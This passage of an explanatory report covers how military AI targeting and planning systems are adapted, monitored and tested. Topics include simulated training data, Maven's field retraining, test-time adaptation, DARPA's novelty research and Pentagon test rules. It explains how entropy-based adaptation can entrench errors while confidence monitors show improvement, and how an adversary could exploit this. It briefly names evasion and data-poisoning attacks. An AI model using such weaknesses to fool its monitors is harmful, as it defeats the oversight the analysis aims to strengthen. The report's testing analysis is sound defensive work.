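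Its recommendations follow from these risks. Commanders should decide in advance when and where a unit may use a system, and change those limits as conditions change. Operators should train on its weaknesses, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly, because a system that worked last month may now face a different enemy. Each unit should also have an officer who records the system's errors and passes them on. For the infrared weapons, the officer could warn other units to check every plan against the weather until the developers add it to the system.

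## Adapting models to new conditions

A unit can work around a known fault, such as a planning tool's failure to account for clouds, until the developers fix it. To fix a model that learned from examples, developers usually have to train it further on examples of the new conditions. They can simulate these examples before deployment, collect real ones on arrival, or build a system that adjusts itself in use. Examples collected later resemble the actual conditions more closely, but they leave less time to check the changed model.

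### Training on simulated images

Few forces can collect radar images of an opponent's newest launcher, but they can simulate them. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Developers build a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle, using photographs and video clips if they have no drawings. Software then calculates how radar waves would bounce off the model from each direction.

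Simulated radar images of vehicles differ from measured ones for two main reasons. Errors in the computer model of the vehicle put some of its bright points in the wrong places, and simulators typically place the vehicle on a uniform rough surface that reflects radar differently from real ground. A network trained only on simulated images can learn features that exist only in the simulation.

Kim and colleagues countered this with domain randomisation, which varies the unrealistic features so much during training that the network can't rely on them. Each time the network trained on an image, there was a 50% chance that the software would first alter it in three steps:

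1. It fitted three overlapping bell curves to the brightness of the image's pixels. The two darker curves mostly described the ground and the radar shadow, and the brightest mostly described the vehicle.
2. It added random noise to the whole image.
3. It changed the average brightness of the two darker curves by up to 60% and their spread by up to 40%, left the third curve alone, and adjusted the noisy image to match.

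The researchers trained eight networks on simulated images of ten military vehicle types and tested them on measured images.

| Training images | Accuracy of ResNet18 | Range across eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, unaltered | 52% | 36–79% |
| With added noise | 62% | 56–86% |
| With noise and changes in contrast | 90% | 84–92% |
| With the full method | 95% | 88–95% |

Most of the gain came from simple changes in noise and contrast, and the bell curves added another 2 to 8 percentage points. The test was also narrow. The training images covered depression angles of 14° to 16° and the test images 17°, and all of them showed the vehicles from the same 70° arc. Each simulated image had a close measured counterpart. A model of an enemy launcher built from video clips would be less exact, and the study does not show how much that would reduce accuracy.

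Rainey and colleagues' networks, also trained on noisy simulated images, did less well on measured images, especially at a steeper angle. Developers can at least simulate any angle they expect to need, which is much cheaper than collecting images at that angle by aircraft.

### Retuning on local data

Using real images from the area of operations avoids the errors of simulation. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the Maven Smart System grew, tried this in December 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the team had trained its software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, then deployed it at an undisclosed location in the region. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the location differed from the training video, for example in having more scrub,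 fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals.

A few days into the trial, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. The team revised it six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%. The account omits how the team measured accuracy. If the team tested the software on video from the same flights that supplied the corrections, the 80% partly reflects scenes the software had just trained on.

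Analysts made the corrections by telling the software when it had mislabelled an object. But an analyst who checks only the boxes on the screen will correct false alarms and not the vehicles that the software missed, so retraining could raise precision without improving recall.

In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018), Lt. Col. Garry Floyd described a "Train AI" button on Maven's screen and said the system had about six updates in five days in Africa. He favoured giving troops a tool with "an 80 percent capability" and retraining it from the first day. This approach is reasonable for counting cars in surveillance video but much riskier for choosing targets, because early errors could kill people before anyone corrects them.

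Later programmes report faster retraining, but not how accurate the retrained models are. RACER, a DARPA programme, developed software that lets off-road vehicles drive themselves without GPS or prepared routes. In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), programme manager Stuart Young said that retraining for new terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the US Navy cut the time to update target-detection models on underwater drones from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. That work began with mine clearance, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports a contract to continue and expand it.

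The supplier, Domino, has since claimed that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. Even with faster software, the Navy would still need labelled examples of the Iranian mines.

An ally can sometimes provide training examples. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine has given British companies access to its battlefield data for developing AI drones. Local data, however, contain many images of common vehicles and few of rare ones. Retuning a model on such data could therefore make a rarely seen launcher harder to recognise, as uneven viewing angles did in Shaya's library experiment.

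### Monitoring drift

Thomas (2026) reports in *Synthetic and federated training* that armed forces are increasingly considering drones that learn from the battlefield in real time. Such learning depends on noticing when conditions have changed. Drift monitoring compares a group of recent inputs with a reference group, while a detector for unfamiliar inputs scores one image at a time.

Suppose such a detector flags 5% of images in normal conditions. Among 1,000 independent images, it would flag 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. A day with 80 flags would be more than four standard deviations above the average and would almost certainly indicate a change.

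Video frames are not independent, though. If the 1,000 images consist of 20 nearly identical frames of each of 50 vehicles, the standard deviation is about 31 flags, and a count of 80 is within ordinary variation. The monitor should count vehicles or flights instead of frames.

A drift monitor that compares each day's images with the previous day's can miss dirt building up slowly on a lens, while one that compares them with the original test data can catch it. Neither would detect concept shift, such as launchers being hidden under civilian truck covers, because it shows up only in confirmed labels, for example from patrols. A drift alarm does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen, since a change of season can alter every image without affecting the model's answers.

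### How test-time adaptation works and locks in errors

Test-time adaptation changes a network during use without any correct labels. One common method relies on entropy, a measure of how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has an equal share. The method rests on the assumption that a network suited to its conditions usually gives confident answers. It has four steps:

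1. The network classifies a batch of new images.
2. The software calculates the average entropy of the answers.
3. It works out which small changes to a few of the network's adjustable values, often those that rescale its features, would lower that average.
4. It makes the changes and moves on to the next batch.

Rescaling that makes a model's answers more confident can help when fog has dulled every image in a similar way. Most of the answers may still be right but have low confidence, and the rescaling can also correct some of the wrong ones.

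Updating a network to reduce the entropy of its predictions can reinforce its mistakes, because entropy does not depend on which class is right. Suppose the network gives an unfamiliar-looking launcher 60% for "truck" and 40% for "launcher", an entropy of 0.67. A split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33 whichever class is ahead, and the quickest way to reduce entropy from the starting point is to raise the probability of "truck". If a batch contains many such launchers, the update makes "truck" more likely for the next one, and the following update strengthens the error further.

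Confidence rises and entropy falls with every batch, so a monitor that tracks either measure would show an improvement. An opponent could exploit this by repeatedly driving the same disguised vehicle past the sensor.

Developers can reduce the risk by changing only a few of the network's values and by excluding images that an unfamiliarity detector flags. They can also store the original network, test each update on a small labelled set, and return to the original if accuracy falls. That set needs examples of the new conditions, because testing on old images alone can show that the network has kept its earlier abilities but not that it has learned anything correct about the fog.

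### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

Test-time adaptation mainly addresses changes in appearance. Between 2019 and 2023, DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) also studied changes in how things work. It focused on novelty, meaning a change in the world that breaks an assumption built into a system or learned by it. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* gives the examples of an adversary's surprise actions, fluctuating weather and unfamiliar terrain.

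*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, looks back on the DARPA programme. Ten teams designed agents, which are programs that choose actions, and six other teams tested them. DARPA kept the two groups apart because designers who test their own agents can't be surprised by the novelties. The tests used games such as Monopoly and Angry Birds, image and activity recognition, and a military simulation.

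An agent had to detect that something had changed, characterise the change (work out what it was) and accommodate it (perform well again). It had to do this quickly and by itself, unlike Maven's software, which its developers updated.

### Scenario Zero and the eight levels of novelty

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by US Navy researchers, applies these ideas to a simulated mission called Scenario Zero. An agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store while avoiding two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When the range grows, the missiles destroy the jet before it reaches the target. The agent does not detect the change, so it sends more aircraft, and the missiles destroy those too.

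SAIL-ON sorted novelties into eight levels. The table combines chess examples from Holder and colleagues with examples from Scenario Zero.

| Level | Change in chess | Change in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects (things without goals) | The board has more columns | Civilian towns stand near the target |
| 2. Agents (things with goals) | The opponent uses a new opening | The missiles have a longer range |
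| 3. Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | A launcher becomes mobile |
| 4. Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting places | A launcher stands in more difficult terrain |
| 5. Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the player a piece | A sensor sends the jet false data |
| 6. Environment (earlier called "rules") | All pieces move forward every three turns | Every order to fire takes effect late |
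| 7. Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | The launchers' task becomes destroying the jet |
| 8. Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | An enemy fighter appears during the mission |

A higher level involves a more complex part of the world, but it is not necessarily harder to handle. Some changes fit more than one level.

The agent in Scenario Zero keeps losing aircraft because it doesn't change its model of the mission. Suppose the model gives the missiles a range of 45 km, the planned route passes 48 km from a launcher, and the agent expects each jet to have a 95% chance of surviving. If the model were right, the chance of two losses in a row would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Two losses would therefore be strong evidence that conditions were new, but an agent that doesn't compare its predictions with the results will plan the same route a third time.

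Working out what changed, and by how much, is harder. A longer missile range, an extra launcher or an enemy fighter could each explain the losses. Even if the agent correctly attributes them to range, a hit at 48 km shows only that the missiles can reach at least that far, so 52 km may also be unsafe.

To vary the difficulty, Chadwick and colleagues set the new range at 50 km (easy), 55 km (medium) or 60 km (hard). They planned to replace these fixed numbers with normal distributions centred on the same values, with standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. A detour that stayed 60 km from the launcher would then be out of range in almost all the easy cases and 98% of the medium ones, but only half of the hard ones.

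The agent scores 1 if it destroys the target in time without losses, 0.5 if it aborts the mission without losses, and 0 if it loses aircraft without destroying the target or runs out of time. Chadwick and colleagues take a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty and understood it well enough to abort. But an agent that never took off would also score 0.5 every time, so evaluators need separate measures of detection.

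### How the programme measured detection and recovery

In a SAIL-ON trial, an agent works through a series of games or missions, and the evaluators introduce a novelty at a point it does not know. They also test a baseline agent that makes no attempt to handle novelty. Three measures describe detection:

- the share of trials in which the agent reports a novelty after it appears and not before;
- the average number of games before the report in those trials;
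- the share of trials with a false alarm before the novelty.

Two ratios describe how well the agent then performs:

novelty reaction performance = agent's result after the novelty ÷ baseline's result before it

performance task improvement = agent's result after ÷ (agent's result after + baseline's result after)

If the baseline wins 65% of games before the novelty and 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, the agent's reaction performance is 92% (60/65). Its task improvement is 67% (60/90), where 50% would mean no advantage over the baseline. The evaluators calculate both measures over all the games after the novelty and again over the first 10% of those games. The early scores are especially relevant to war because later success does not replace aircraft already lost.

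*NovPhy* (2023), a test based on the physics of Angry Birds, prioritizes adapting to a change over detecting it, because an agent in real use has to keep doing its job. Holder and colleagues report that people still did better than AI agents on its novel tasks.

### The Monopoly evaluations

An independent team tested agents on a version of Monopoly with unannounced changes. Some changes are obvious, and others are as subtle as the biased die described in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025). If a die shows six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth, 100 rolls produce about 25 sixes instead of 17. That difference is only about two standard deviations, so an agent may play for some time before it can be confident that the die has changed.

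*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a Monopoly-playing agent from Arizona State University and Tufts University. The agent looked one move ahead and judged each possible position using rents, dice odds and other attributes, updating them when it noticed a change. In each trial, it played 100 games against three standard opponents. A novel change to the game began in one of these games and remained for the rest.

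| Novelty | Correctly detected | Agent's win rate | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New classes, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| New classes, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| New classes, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attributes, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
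| Changed representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| Changed representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

New classes include new kinds of property or action. Attributes include rents and mortgage rates, and changes in representation include moving properties elsewhere on the board.

The agent's detection rate for novelties ranged from 32% to 90%, but was a poor predictor of how often it won. It detected only 32% of the hard changes in representation, yet won 82% of those games, more than it usually did. It detected 48% of the hard new classes but won only 29% of those games, close to the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. This is probably because the agent could update a rent or the odds of a die, but could not include a new class in its formula. Its designers could not easily check this explanation because the evaluators kept the novelties secret for future tests.

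*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes a later agent from the same universities. The agent compared the expected state of the board with the actual one and searched for rule changes that would explain the difference. It detected every novelty in eight of nine settings and 80% in the ninth, without false alarms. Its reaction performance ranged from 113% to 152%.

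Since the baseline won 65% of its games, those scores correspond to win rates of about 74% to 99%. They do not measure how much the novelty hurt the agent's performance, because they compare it with the baseline's earlier results instead of the agent's own. The published tests covered changes to actions, interactions and relations but not new objects, so they do not show whether the new agent had overcome the earlier one's main weakness.

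### Results in a military simulator

In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2024), Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested an agent called HYDRA on missions like Scenario Zero. As a precedent for the longer missile range, they cite the American U-2 spy plane that Soviet air defences shot down when it was supposedly out of reach.

HYDRA plans with a written model of the mission and revises that model after a battle:

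1. It compares the predicted outcome with the real one and adds up the differences, giving extra weight to lost aircraft.
2. If the total passes a threshold, it tries changes from a list that its developers chose, such as extending a missile's range by one square of the map or adding a zone of bad weather.
3. It calculates what the original plan would have led to under each change and keeps the change that best explains the outcome. When several fit equally well, it prefers the smallest.
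4. It plans the next battle with the revised model.

The comparison agent was the same except that it never revised its model. These results are from the more detailed of two simulators, after the novelty was introduced.

| Novelty | Targets destroyed without revision | Targets destroyed by HYDRA | HYDRA's aircraft that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site next to the target | 0% | 5% | 100% |
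| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 64% |
| Target harder to destroy | 0% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% |

HYDRA destroyed the protected site in 5% of battles (first row), which is a success because the right response was to cancel the attack. The other agent destroyed the site every time. With the longer missile range, HYDRA saved many aircraft that the other agent would have lost, but it rarely completed the mission. In the simpler simulator, it destroyed every target with the longer missile range.

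The ability to adapt also made HYDRA less effective before anything changed. In the missile-range test, it raised false alarms in 22% of cases and destroyed 78% of targets. In the target-strength test, the figures were 17% and 83%. The unrevised agent destroyed every target in both tests. HYDRA's two percentages add up to 100% in each test, which suggests that it mistook ordinary failures for changes in the world. Chao and colleagues also note that HYDRA's model of the detailed simulator was incomplete.

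HYDRA sometimes succeeded with a wrong explanation. When the novelty was an enemy fighter, it often inferred that the missiles' range had grown, and its new route around the missiles happened to avoid the fighter too. An agent can retain such an error indefinitely because it no longer flies through the area where it could detect that the range is unchanged. If the fighter moves, the agent will lose aircraft again. HYDRA also learns only after a battle, so it may have to lose an aircraft before it changes the plan.

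### Whether game results apply to war

The argument for studying novelty in games is that the same kinds of change occur in many domains. An opponent's new opening in chess and a longer missile range both belong to the "agents" level, so one agent could use the same general method to respond to both. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring how complex each domain is, both in itself and relative to an agent's skills. Such measurements might predict how much harder a task will become when an agent moves from a game to the real world.

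Researchers cannot yet predict how difficult a task will be. Holder and colleagues concluded after the programme that no clear set of variables determines it. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose planning software worked in simulation, where every change in the sensor data meant a real change in the world. In the open sea, noise constantly altered the data. Such software tends to keep finding discrepancies and replanning, which can make the vehicle freeze or drift off course. The vehicle worked in open water only after its developers made the software group similar readings.

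The Monopoly trials also differed from war in that they introduced one novelty at a time and losing a game had no consequences. Chadwick and colleagues recall that NATO faced several surprises at once over Serbia in 1999, including air defences that forced its aircraft to fly higher than planned and missile crews that controlled their radar emissions to avoid detection.

HYDRA is the best evidence that a method can transfer, because versions of it had already worked in Angry Birds and a Minecraft-like game. But developers had to write a new model of the mission and choose by hand which parts of it the agent could revise. Its scores transferred poorly even between two simulators, falling from 100% to 9% of targets when the missile range grew. The programme's testing method, which used hidden novelties and independent evaluators, therefore seems more transferable than its results. Holder and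 colleagues acknowledge that keeping the novelties secret makes the results hard for other researchers to verify.

The retrospective also found that good performance did not depend directly on detecting novelties accurately, and that characterising a novelty did little to help agents adapt to it. Some agents did well because their methods did not rely on the details that changed. Similarly, a mission planner could use routes with a wide safety margin, which would protect an aircraft from a modest increase in missile range even before anyone noticed it.

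The results apply more to planning than to target recognition. An agent in a game gets feedback on its actions, and a planner likewise learns when a jet has not returned. A classifier that mislabels a launcher as a truck gets no such feedback, so someone has to supply the right label.

### Why a changed model needs new tests

A network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so training it on desert images can change its answers about snow. Holder and colleagues describe the extreme case, catastrophic forgetting, in which a system abruptly loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. Developers can mix old examples into the new training data or penalise large changes to what the network learned before. Both methods reduce forgetting, but neither guarantees that the network will keep a particular ability.

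An update can damage a network without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, or 90%, both before and after an update. The update may have corrected 60 old errors and introduced 60 new ones. If all the new errors are on images of launchers, the system has become much less useful.

The network's safeguards also need new tests after an update. Developers set the temperature, the conformal threshold and the threshold for flagging unfamiliar images using the old network's scores and features. With the new network, the same flagging threshold may flag a different share of images, and conformal sets designed to contain the correct label 90% of the time may do so less often. Operators who learned which vehicles the old version confused may also trust the new version where it makes different mistakes.

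After a model is revised, the test images remain usable, as do earlier results for parts that have not changed, such as the sensor. Rerunning a stored set of images may take minutes, but repeating flights or trials with operators takes much longer. Maven's team made six revisions in about eight days, an average of little more than a day per version, so a two-day field trial would often have ended after the version it was testing had been replaced.

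Systems that adapt by themselves are harder to test, because two aircraft that start with identical software can differ after a week of flying over different terrain. A test of one is then only partial evidence about the other. A force can limit the problem by freezing the software during each mission, storing every version, and using an update only after it passes the tests required for changed systems.

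## Measuring reliability before a system is fielded

Testing a changed system has the same limits as testing a new one. A force can run only a limited number of trials, and each trial is evidence only about the conditions in which it took place.

### What a run of successes can establish

Suppose testers show a target classifier 300 vehicles and it labels every one correctly. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails can get through 300 trials by luck. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

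(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system with a failure rate of 0.99% has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more trials, and so does allowing for a failure or two.

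| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Testers have to choose the column before they start. If they keep testing until they get 299 trials in a row without a failure, almost any system will pass eventually. Good systems can also fail the test in the strictest column. A system that fails 0.5% of the time comfortably meets a 1% requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

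The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 images show ten vehicles, 30 times each, a classifier that recognises a vehicle once will probably recognise it again. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of images per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between results on the same vehicle. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images give about as much information as 19 independent trials, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 14%.

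The 1% limit applies to the overall mix of conditions in the test. If 290 of the 300 vehicles were in clear weather and ten in snow, the ten successes in snow are consistent with a failure rate there as high as 26%.

A planner might want the 1% assurance separately for every combination of season, terrain, viewing angle, vehicle type and degree of concealment. With four levels of each factor, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, which would require 306,176 trials at 299 each. A team running 20 independent trials a day would need about 42 years, and developers would have replaced the software long before then.

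### Testing fewer combinations

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed by covering every combination of a few conditions instead of every combination of all of them. The US Department of Defense recommends it, among other methods, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), its rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions, while developmental testing takes place during design.

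Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of levels.

| Test | Season | Terrain | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer | Open | Shallow |
| 2 | Summer | Woodland | Steep |
| 3 | Winter | Open | Steep |
| 4 | Winter | Woodland | Shallow |

Winter and summer each appear with both terrains and both angles, but no test shows woodland in winter from a steep angle. For the planner's five factors, 16 well-chosen combinations cover every pair of levels, 64 cover every group of three, and 256 cover every group of four.

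Engineers developed the method for ordinary software, where a fault usually depends on only a few settings and appears whenever they occur together. A classifier may instead fail on 30% of vehicles in snowy woods, and a single trial would miss that weakness seven times out of ten. Testers therefore have to repeat each combination. With 20 vehicles in each of the 16 combinations, a test without any failures would support these limits:

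| Conditions | Trials | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 16 combinations | 320 | 0.9% |
| Any one level, such as snow | 80 | 3.7% |
| Any one pair, such as snow and woodland | 20 | 14% |
| Any one of the 1,008 untested combinations | 0 | No limit |

The design would also miss most weaknesses that depend on three conditions at once, because its 16 combinations include only a quarter (160) of the 640 possible groups of three levels across the five factors.

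A designed experiment uses the same trials to estimate how much each condition changes performance, and then predicts the results for combinations that nobody tested. A simple version multiplies odds:

odds of a correct label = baseline odds × effect of snow × effect of a steep angle

Suppose the baseline odds of a correct answer are 19 to 1, which is 95% accuracy, and that snow multiplies them by 0.4 and a steep angle by 0.3. The predicted odds with both are 2.28 to 1, or 70% accuracy. With five factors of four levels each, a model that multiplies odds in this way has 16 numbers to estimate, so testing 16 combinations can be enough. Adding a separate effect for every pair of levels from different factors brings the total to 106 numbers.

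The smaller number of trials is enough only if conditions combine in this simple way. If the classifier recognises tanks from above mainly by the outline of the turret, and snow blurs that outline, its accuracy on tanks seen from above in snow could be far below 70%. Testers can check for this by using some of their trials on combinations that the experiment was designed to skip.

### Why results between test points are uncertain for learned models

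Testers usually assume that performance changes smoothly with a numerical factor such as viewing angle. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 5% at both 30° and 60°. If the rate can't change by more than half a percentage point per degree, it is at most 12.5% at 45°. If nobody knows how fast the rate can change, the two results set no limit on it at the angles in between.

For many older systems, engineers can use physics to predict performance they haven't measured. They know how a radio signal weakens with distance, so they can test a receiver at a few ranges and calculate the rest. A learned classifier's performance also depends on which conditions its training images cover. If its developers trained it at 30° and 60°, tests at those two angles measure it where it is strongest and miss any drop between them. In Shaya's radar experiments, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73% when the training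 and test angles were 15° apart, so the size of the gap alone would not have been enough to predict it.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The causes it lists include sensitivity to small changes in the input, a complex dependence on the training data, and the number of adjustable values, which can reach hundreds of millions in an image-recognition model. Those values generally have no simple interpretation, so a tester can't inspect them to find where performance will drop. Frequent changes to the software also make it harder to generalise from any particular test.

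The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For a small enough network, a proof might establish that no change in brightness within a stated range can alter the label of a particular image, including changes that fall between test points. But the proof requires an exact mathematical description of the range, and nobody has one for the range of images that show a T-72 tank under snow.

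Testing a system under conditions that fall between those in its training data is a cheaper safeguard. If test results at angles of 30° and 60° suggest 95% accuracy at 45°, a few dozen trials at 45° will expose a large error in that prediction. Testers can choose these conditions well only if the developers tell them which conditions the training data cover.

### The Pentagon's rules for test data

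*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, separates four collections of data.

| Dataset | Use | Relation to the training data | Available to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | – | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it learns and choosing its settings | Same population | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's capabilities and limits | May be the same population | Yes |
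| Independent test | Measuring performance in operational conditions | No examples in common | No |

The fourth set is the most important for unfamiliar conditions. It must contain both familiar and out-of-distribution samples, reflect realistic operations and allow for erroneous inputs. Each programme appoints a trusted agent to help the testers maintain the test data, and the testers keep the independent set away from the developers. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme likewise separated designers from evaluators.

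Banning shared examples between the training and test sets does not ensure that the sets are independent, because two video frames taken a second apart count as different examples even though they show the same vehicle in the same place. Even the MSTAR test would meet the ban. A stricter rule would keep all data from any one vehicle, site or day in only one of the two sets.

Second, the manual sets no minimum share of unfamiliar samples and no measure of how unfamiliar they must be. It suggests that testers measure how much the test data differ from the training data and how well they match the real environment, but leaves the criteria to them. The share of unfamiliar samples they choose can change the result. For example, a classifier that is right on 96% of familiar images and 30% of unfamiliar ones scores 93% overall if 5% of the test images are unfamiliar, and 63% if half are.

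Third, an independent set loses its value with repeated use, even if the developers see only the scores. Suppose they test 20 versions, all 90% accurate, on a set of 300 images. Chance alone typically moves each score by 1.7 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would score about 93% if their errors were unrelated. Choosing that version would make the system look better without improving it. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which helps if the final decision uses the new images in place of old ones.

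Other provisions address possible differences between the tested model and the fielded one. Training the same design twice on the same data can produce two different models, so testers must allow for this randomness. They must also consider the effects of compression, which developers use to fit a large model onto a small processor, such as one in a drone, because the original model's score may not apply to the compressed version. Tests must also cover the whole system, including whether users can predict its actions and notice when it goes beyond its limits.

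The manual requires a separate set of attacks to test a system against deliberate deception. These include evasion, in which an opponent manipulates inputs to cause errors, and data poisoning, in which the opponent corrupts the data used to build the model. Such tests can show that an attack works, but the share of attacks that succeed does not measure the error rate in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately seek failures.

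Simulation can supply conditions that are too rare or dangerous to stage. The independent set may contain synthetic images, but test plans must identify them, and testers should report those results separately because a simulated launcher can be easier or harder to recognise than a real one. Testers can check a simulator by running it on cases they have also tested in the field. If the system's error rate is 5% in simulation but 12% in the field trial, testers should place little trust in the simulator's results for weather they have not tested in the field.

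### Systems outside the rules, and accreditation

The manual concentrates on models trained on examples labeled with the correct answers. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions. The Pentagon intends to add both when test procedures mature, but in July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the original version without changes. The guidebook also leaves generative AI to a later edition, and the acquisition entries in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* show no new edition between the guidebook's release and April 2026.

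This manual has no equivalent operational-testing procedures for the language models that summarise reports and draft plans. Extending the existing procedures would be difficult because a target classifier picks an answer from a fixed list, and each answer is right or wrong, whereas a language model can write a plan in countless ways, and two experienced officers may disagree about whether a given plan would work. A test also has to cover the search that supplies the model's documents.

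Accreditation, a formal decision that a model is acceptable for a stated purpose, can also control which systems enter use. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, announced a pilot programme in 2024 to accredit computer-vision models. An accreditation is useful to a commander if it names the version, sensor, region and object types that the evidence covers. Without those limits, units may treat a model accredited for counting aircraft at desert airfields as generally reliable. The accreditation also has to lapse when the model changes. Maven was revised six times in about eight days, and giving each version the 1% assurance would have taken 1,794 trials, at 299 per version.

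### Who does the testing

The US has been shrinking the office that oversees this work while speeding up its adoption of AI. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee weapons tests independently. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work, and to cut its civilian staff.

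*Weapon Systems Testing*, a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, shows the order's effect on the testing office. The civilian posts in the report's staffing table add up to 89 before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives a higher starting figure, 126. The number of programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

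The reorganisation streamlined some processes, and Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. But the staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

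Some of the fastest programmes receive the least oversight. As of February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on the "middle tier" path for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to Defense News. Staff worried that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. GAO examined weapons testing in general, so its report does not show how many AI systems have gone without adequate tests. A loss of specialists is still likely to harm AI testing, because testers need to understand training data and statistics as well as weapons.

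A second audit examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, notes that officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February. The division responsible for the approach, whose tasks include test and evaluation, had then filled three of its ten authorised posts, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The working council that coordinates the approach did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance for generative AI. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing.

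GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know whether there would be any. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. The ten cases can't represent all 378, but they show that some offices lacked basic information about their own systems.

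Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force described companies' proprietary models as lacking transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Testers who don't know what a model was trained on can't tell which test images are unfamiliar to it or whether the independent test set is actually independent, and more staff would not solve this problem. *DoD Manual 5000.101* instructs test organisations to seek access to training data and models through the purchase contract. That access is probably much harder to get once a company has delivered the system.

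### The removal of public test reports

DOT&E has long published an annual report on weapons tests. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* appeared in March 2026. On 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its public website, according to POGO, a group that monitors the US government.

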